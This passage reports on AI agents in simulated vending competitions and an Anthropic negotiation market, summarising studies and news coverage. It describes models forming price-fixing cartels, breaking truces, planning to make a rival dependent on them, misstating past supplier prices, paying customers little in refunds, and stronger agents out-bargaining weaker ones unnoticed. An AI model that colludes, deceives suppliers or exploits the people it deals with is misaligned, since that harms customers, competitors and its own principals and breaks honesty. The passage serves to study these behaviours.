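Newer experiments let AIs talk to one another. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave over long tasks, runs a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. *Vending-Bench 2* describes how the model finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Its instructions make profit the main goal and its final bank balance the only measure of success. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and may cooperate, but each gets its own score. *Andon Labs*, an online summary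 of the company's tests for Anthropic, quotes an Arena prompt that threatened to shut down the less profitable agents.

In early 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. That June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion there. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This plan went beyond price fixing because it would have given one AI control over another's business.

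In a simulated vending competition in July, a cartel among Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 broke down almost at once. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In TechCrunch's account, which Reece (2026) quotes, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

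Each of the three sellers is tempted to undercut the others. If customers wanted 90 bottles and the sellers split the sales equally at $2.15, each would make a profit of $19.50. A seller that won every customer by charging $2.14 would make $57.60.

Opus was the first to lose, with its water sales falling to zero overnight, according to Sizov (2026) in a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it to the simulated management. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol did complain to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. Management never intervened in these tests, whatever the agents reported.

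Opus was no more reliable as a partner. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus broke 11 truces across all its runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar schemes. Customers also lost out, as Opus paid them only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while Sol paid $655.

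By September, new models were no longer forming cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either. Over four games, GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. The models were still dishonest in other ways. Opus 5.5, for instance, told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had.

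A change this large between two versions of a model suggests that collusion depends a lot on training. Telling an AI not to collude may have less effect. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

The broken truces are some evidence that AIs won't easily unite, but the set-up made betrayal likely. The agents were told to maximise their own profits and were scored individually, and there was no court to enforce a deal. AIs that shared a goal, or could inspect one another, might keep their agreements. The games also can't show whether an AI without such instructions would want to join a cartel, let alone help to seize anyone's property.

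### When one side has the better agent

*Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment Anthropic ran with its own staff, which was less competitive and involved real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then bargained for them without further human involvement. Each employee had a $100 budget. In the market whose deals people carried out, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

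In Anthropic's experiment, all the agents were Claude models, yet they haggled for the people they represented. Sharing a developer, or even the same software, didn't give them a common goal. Anthropic doesn't report any collusion, but the experiment wasn't designed to test for it.

Anthropic ran the market four times at once, mainly to compare a strong agent with a weaker one. In two of the runs everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

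Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study with a similar result, in which stronger agents could exploit weaker ones to get better deals.

People represented by Haiku mostly failed to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. The participants were volunteers from one company trading household goods, so the price gaps may not carry over to other markets. But if people rely on weaker AIs to deal with stronger ones, they could lose a little in every trade without noticing.

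Telling an agent to bargain harder didn't solve the problem. Some participants asked for aggressive tactics, but their agents didn't buy for less, and they didn't sell for significantly more once Anthropic accounted for the participants' higher asking prices.
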